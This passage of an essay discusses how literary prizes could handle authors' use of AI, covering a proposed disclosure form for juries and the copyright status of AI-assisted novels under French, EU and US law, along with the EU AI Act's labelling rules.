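The argument for allowing limited, declared use of AI is that a jury can then distinguish between these four writers, which it cannot do under a total ban. But declaration works only if authors know in advance which uses they can admit without penalty, and if the questions are specific enough that two honest people who used AI in the same way would give the same answers.

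A form with four questions could give a prize's jurors most of the information they need. What did you look up with a chatbot? Did any program change your sentences beyond spelling and grammar? Which passages of the final text contain wording that a program produced? Did an editor or anyone else use such a program on the manuscript? The publisher would ask its editors the same questions, countersign the form and send it in with the book. Using a program for research or to correct spelling and grammar would never count against an author. The jurors would read any generated passages before their first vote and decide whether they deserved their place in the book.

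Jaenada could have filled in this form in five minutes. He could have told the jury about page 215 in confidence and kept his game with readers, as long as the book said somewhere that it hid a generated sentence. Kudan would have listed the chatbot's lines under the third question, and the Akutagawa judges would have known about them before the press did. Mia Ballard's editor would have had to answer the fourth question, which might have saved *Shy Girl*.

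The Pulitzer Prizes have asked entrants in their journalism categories about AI use since the 2024 awards, when five of the 45 finalists disclosed it and two of those five won. Most had used AI to search or sort large amounts of material. So disclosure can work when AI is used for research and the jury doesn't punish it. Nobody has yet shown that disclosure works when AI is used for the prose, and the reaction of the Nebula voters suggests that many writers don't want it to.

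The strongest argument for a ban is probably that small permissions grow. If ten words are acceptable this year, publishers may ask for a paragraph next year and a chapter after that. A jury can refuse at any point, but jurors get used to small changes. Some entrants will also lie on the declaration form, but they would lie under a ban too. Writers who object to how developers trained the models will not accept any use, declared or not, so a better form would not satisfy them.

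### The imprint of a personality

Whether the engineer counts as an author also affects what she can sell. The Prix Pascal manifesto claims that French law has not yet said who owns works written with these machines. This is true in the narrow sense that no French statute deals with such works and the highest court has not ruled on one. In September 2023, several deputies proposed a bill that would have given the rights in works generated without direct human intervention to the people whose works made them possible. Parliament never passed the bill, which would have been very hard to apply because a model learns from millions of books.

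French law protects an original work from the moment of its creation, whatever its genre, merit or purpose. French courts have long taken originality to mean that the work bears the imprint of its author's personality. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires the work to be the author's own intellectual creation, shown through free and creative choices. Ideas and methods are not protected. In a 1986 ruling on software, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, required a personal effort beyond the mere application of an automatic and constraining logic.

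Only a human has a personality to imprint on a work, so a language model can't be an author. The Cour de cassation held in 2015 that a company can't be one either, although a company can acquire an author's rights and own a collective work published under its name. A software firm that entered the Prix Pascal would therefore have to identify the people who made the creative choices.

In 2009 the Court of Justice considered a Danish press-cutting service that stored eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles. It held that even an extract this short may be protected by copyright if it expresses its author's own creation. But if ChatGPT composed Jaenada's ten words, they express nobody's creation, and anyone may probably reuse them.

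The most useful French precedent for a person who directs and selects is about sculpture. In his last years the painter Auguste Renoir had such bad arthritis that he could not model clay, so the young sculptor Richard Guino made a series of works under his direction. Guino later asked the courts to recognise him as co-author, and in 1973 the Cour de cassation agreed, because he had worked with enough freedom for his own personality to show in the sculptures. Renoir remained an author too, although he had hardly touched the clay.

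This helps the engineer, because a person can be the author of a work that someone else physically made. But the court gave part of the authorship to the person who executed the work, because execution involved creative choices. A human collaborator would get credit for the choices of wording that a model makes, but with a model there is nobody to credit. Most likely, the engineer owns the parts she can show are hers and nobody owns the rest.

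The engineer has an argument for owning more. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that a portrait photograph can be original because the photographer chooses the background, pose, lighting and angle, and later the developing technique. Photographers don't make the light that falls on a face, and they may keep one picture out of two hundred. If that kind of selection counts, so should rejecting nine versions of the voting scene and choosing the tenth. But she has less control than a photographer, who knows roughly what will change when he moves the lamp. When she asks for a more stubborn fisherman, she leaves several hundred choices of wording to the model.

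### The American view of prompts

The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. It said that revising a prompt many times doesn't change this, because each attempt is like rolling the dice again. The Office had already applied this reasoning to Jason Allen, who said he had entered at least 624 prompts to make a prizewinning image. It refused to register the image because he would not exclude the part the machine had generated.

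The US Copyright Office accepts three kinds of human contribution as grounds for protection: material the person wrote that remains visible in the output, changes the person made to the output, and a creative selection or arrangement of generated pieces. In 2024 it registered a novel that Elisa Shupe, a disabled American veteran, had written with ChatGPT. The registration protects her selection, coordination and arrangement of the text, but not the generated sentences. Nobody may copy her whole book without permission, but someone who took single sentences and put them in a different order would probably not infringe her copyright.

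A court in Beijing was more generous in 2023, when it protected an AI-generated image because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. French judges could rule either way. They look for a personality in the work, so a director with a strong and consistent vision could qualify, but they would still want to see where in the text she had made her choices.

### What a Prix Pascal winner could license

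If the engineer wins and a Paris publisher offers her a contract, she can transfer the rights in her seed, provided she wrote it herself, and in every passage she composed or substantially rewrote. She can also license the book's structure, along with any characters and plot she developed in detail. She can't transfer an exclusive right in paragraphs the model produced and she merely accepted, because no such right exists. OpenAI, for instance, passes to the user whatever rights it has in the output, but this can't create a copyright the law doesn't recognise.

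The publisher could still sell the novel with some legal protection. A rival who reprinted the whole book would infringe the author's rights in its arrangement. The publisher could also sue for parasitism, a French form of unfair competition in which one business profits from another's investment, and that claim doesn't require copyright. But a rival who copied only one page of the model's prose might well escape liability.

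Film rights depend on how the novelist worked. If she invented the twelve villagers and what each of them knows, a producer has to pay her to use them. If she only asked for a novel about a village that votes on whether to move, and accepted the result, the producer could perhaps use the story without paying her. A careful contract would list the generated passages and limit her guarantee to the rest. She would also promise not to offer the same text to anyone else. The publisher would probably pay her a smaller advance.

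In a lawsuit, the novelist would begin with an advantage, because French law presumes that the person named on a published work is its author. Her opponent would then deny that the text was original, and she would have to identify her own creative choices. Her technical file could decide the case, since a record of four hundred corrections and the reasons for them would strongly support her claim, while a single prompt would strongly undermine it. The manifesto's statement that the winning works are hard for a human being to reproduce alone would also be excellent evidence against her.

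An author who publishes a full account of her method also shows others which parts of her book they may copy. The organisers don't discuss this drawback. As long as nobody knows which sentences came from the model, copying any of the book is risky. Prizes that want honest declarations should therefore let authors give the jury the detailed list of passages in confidence, and require only a general notice in the book itself.

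### What the EU requires on the label

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, do little to require such a notice in novels.

Companies that provide AI systems must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise the material later. Under changes that the EU's institutions agreed in May 2026, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the user's text substantially unchanged, so a grammar checker is exempt. A mark stored in a file disappears when an author pastes the plain text into her manuscript, but a watermark in the wording, such as SynthID-Text, would survive.

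The other duty requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A novel about a failing marriage is plainly outside this rule, and one about a village and the sea almost certainly is too. Even a text covered by the rule needs no notice if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, as happens with any book from an ordinary publishing house.

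The rule is more relevant to the essays that the Prix Pascal now encourages. A self-published essay on rising seas would need a notice if AI agents had written it and the seller had not read it. If she had checked it properly and took responsibility for what it said, she could sell it without one.
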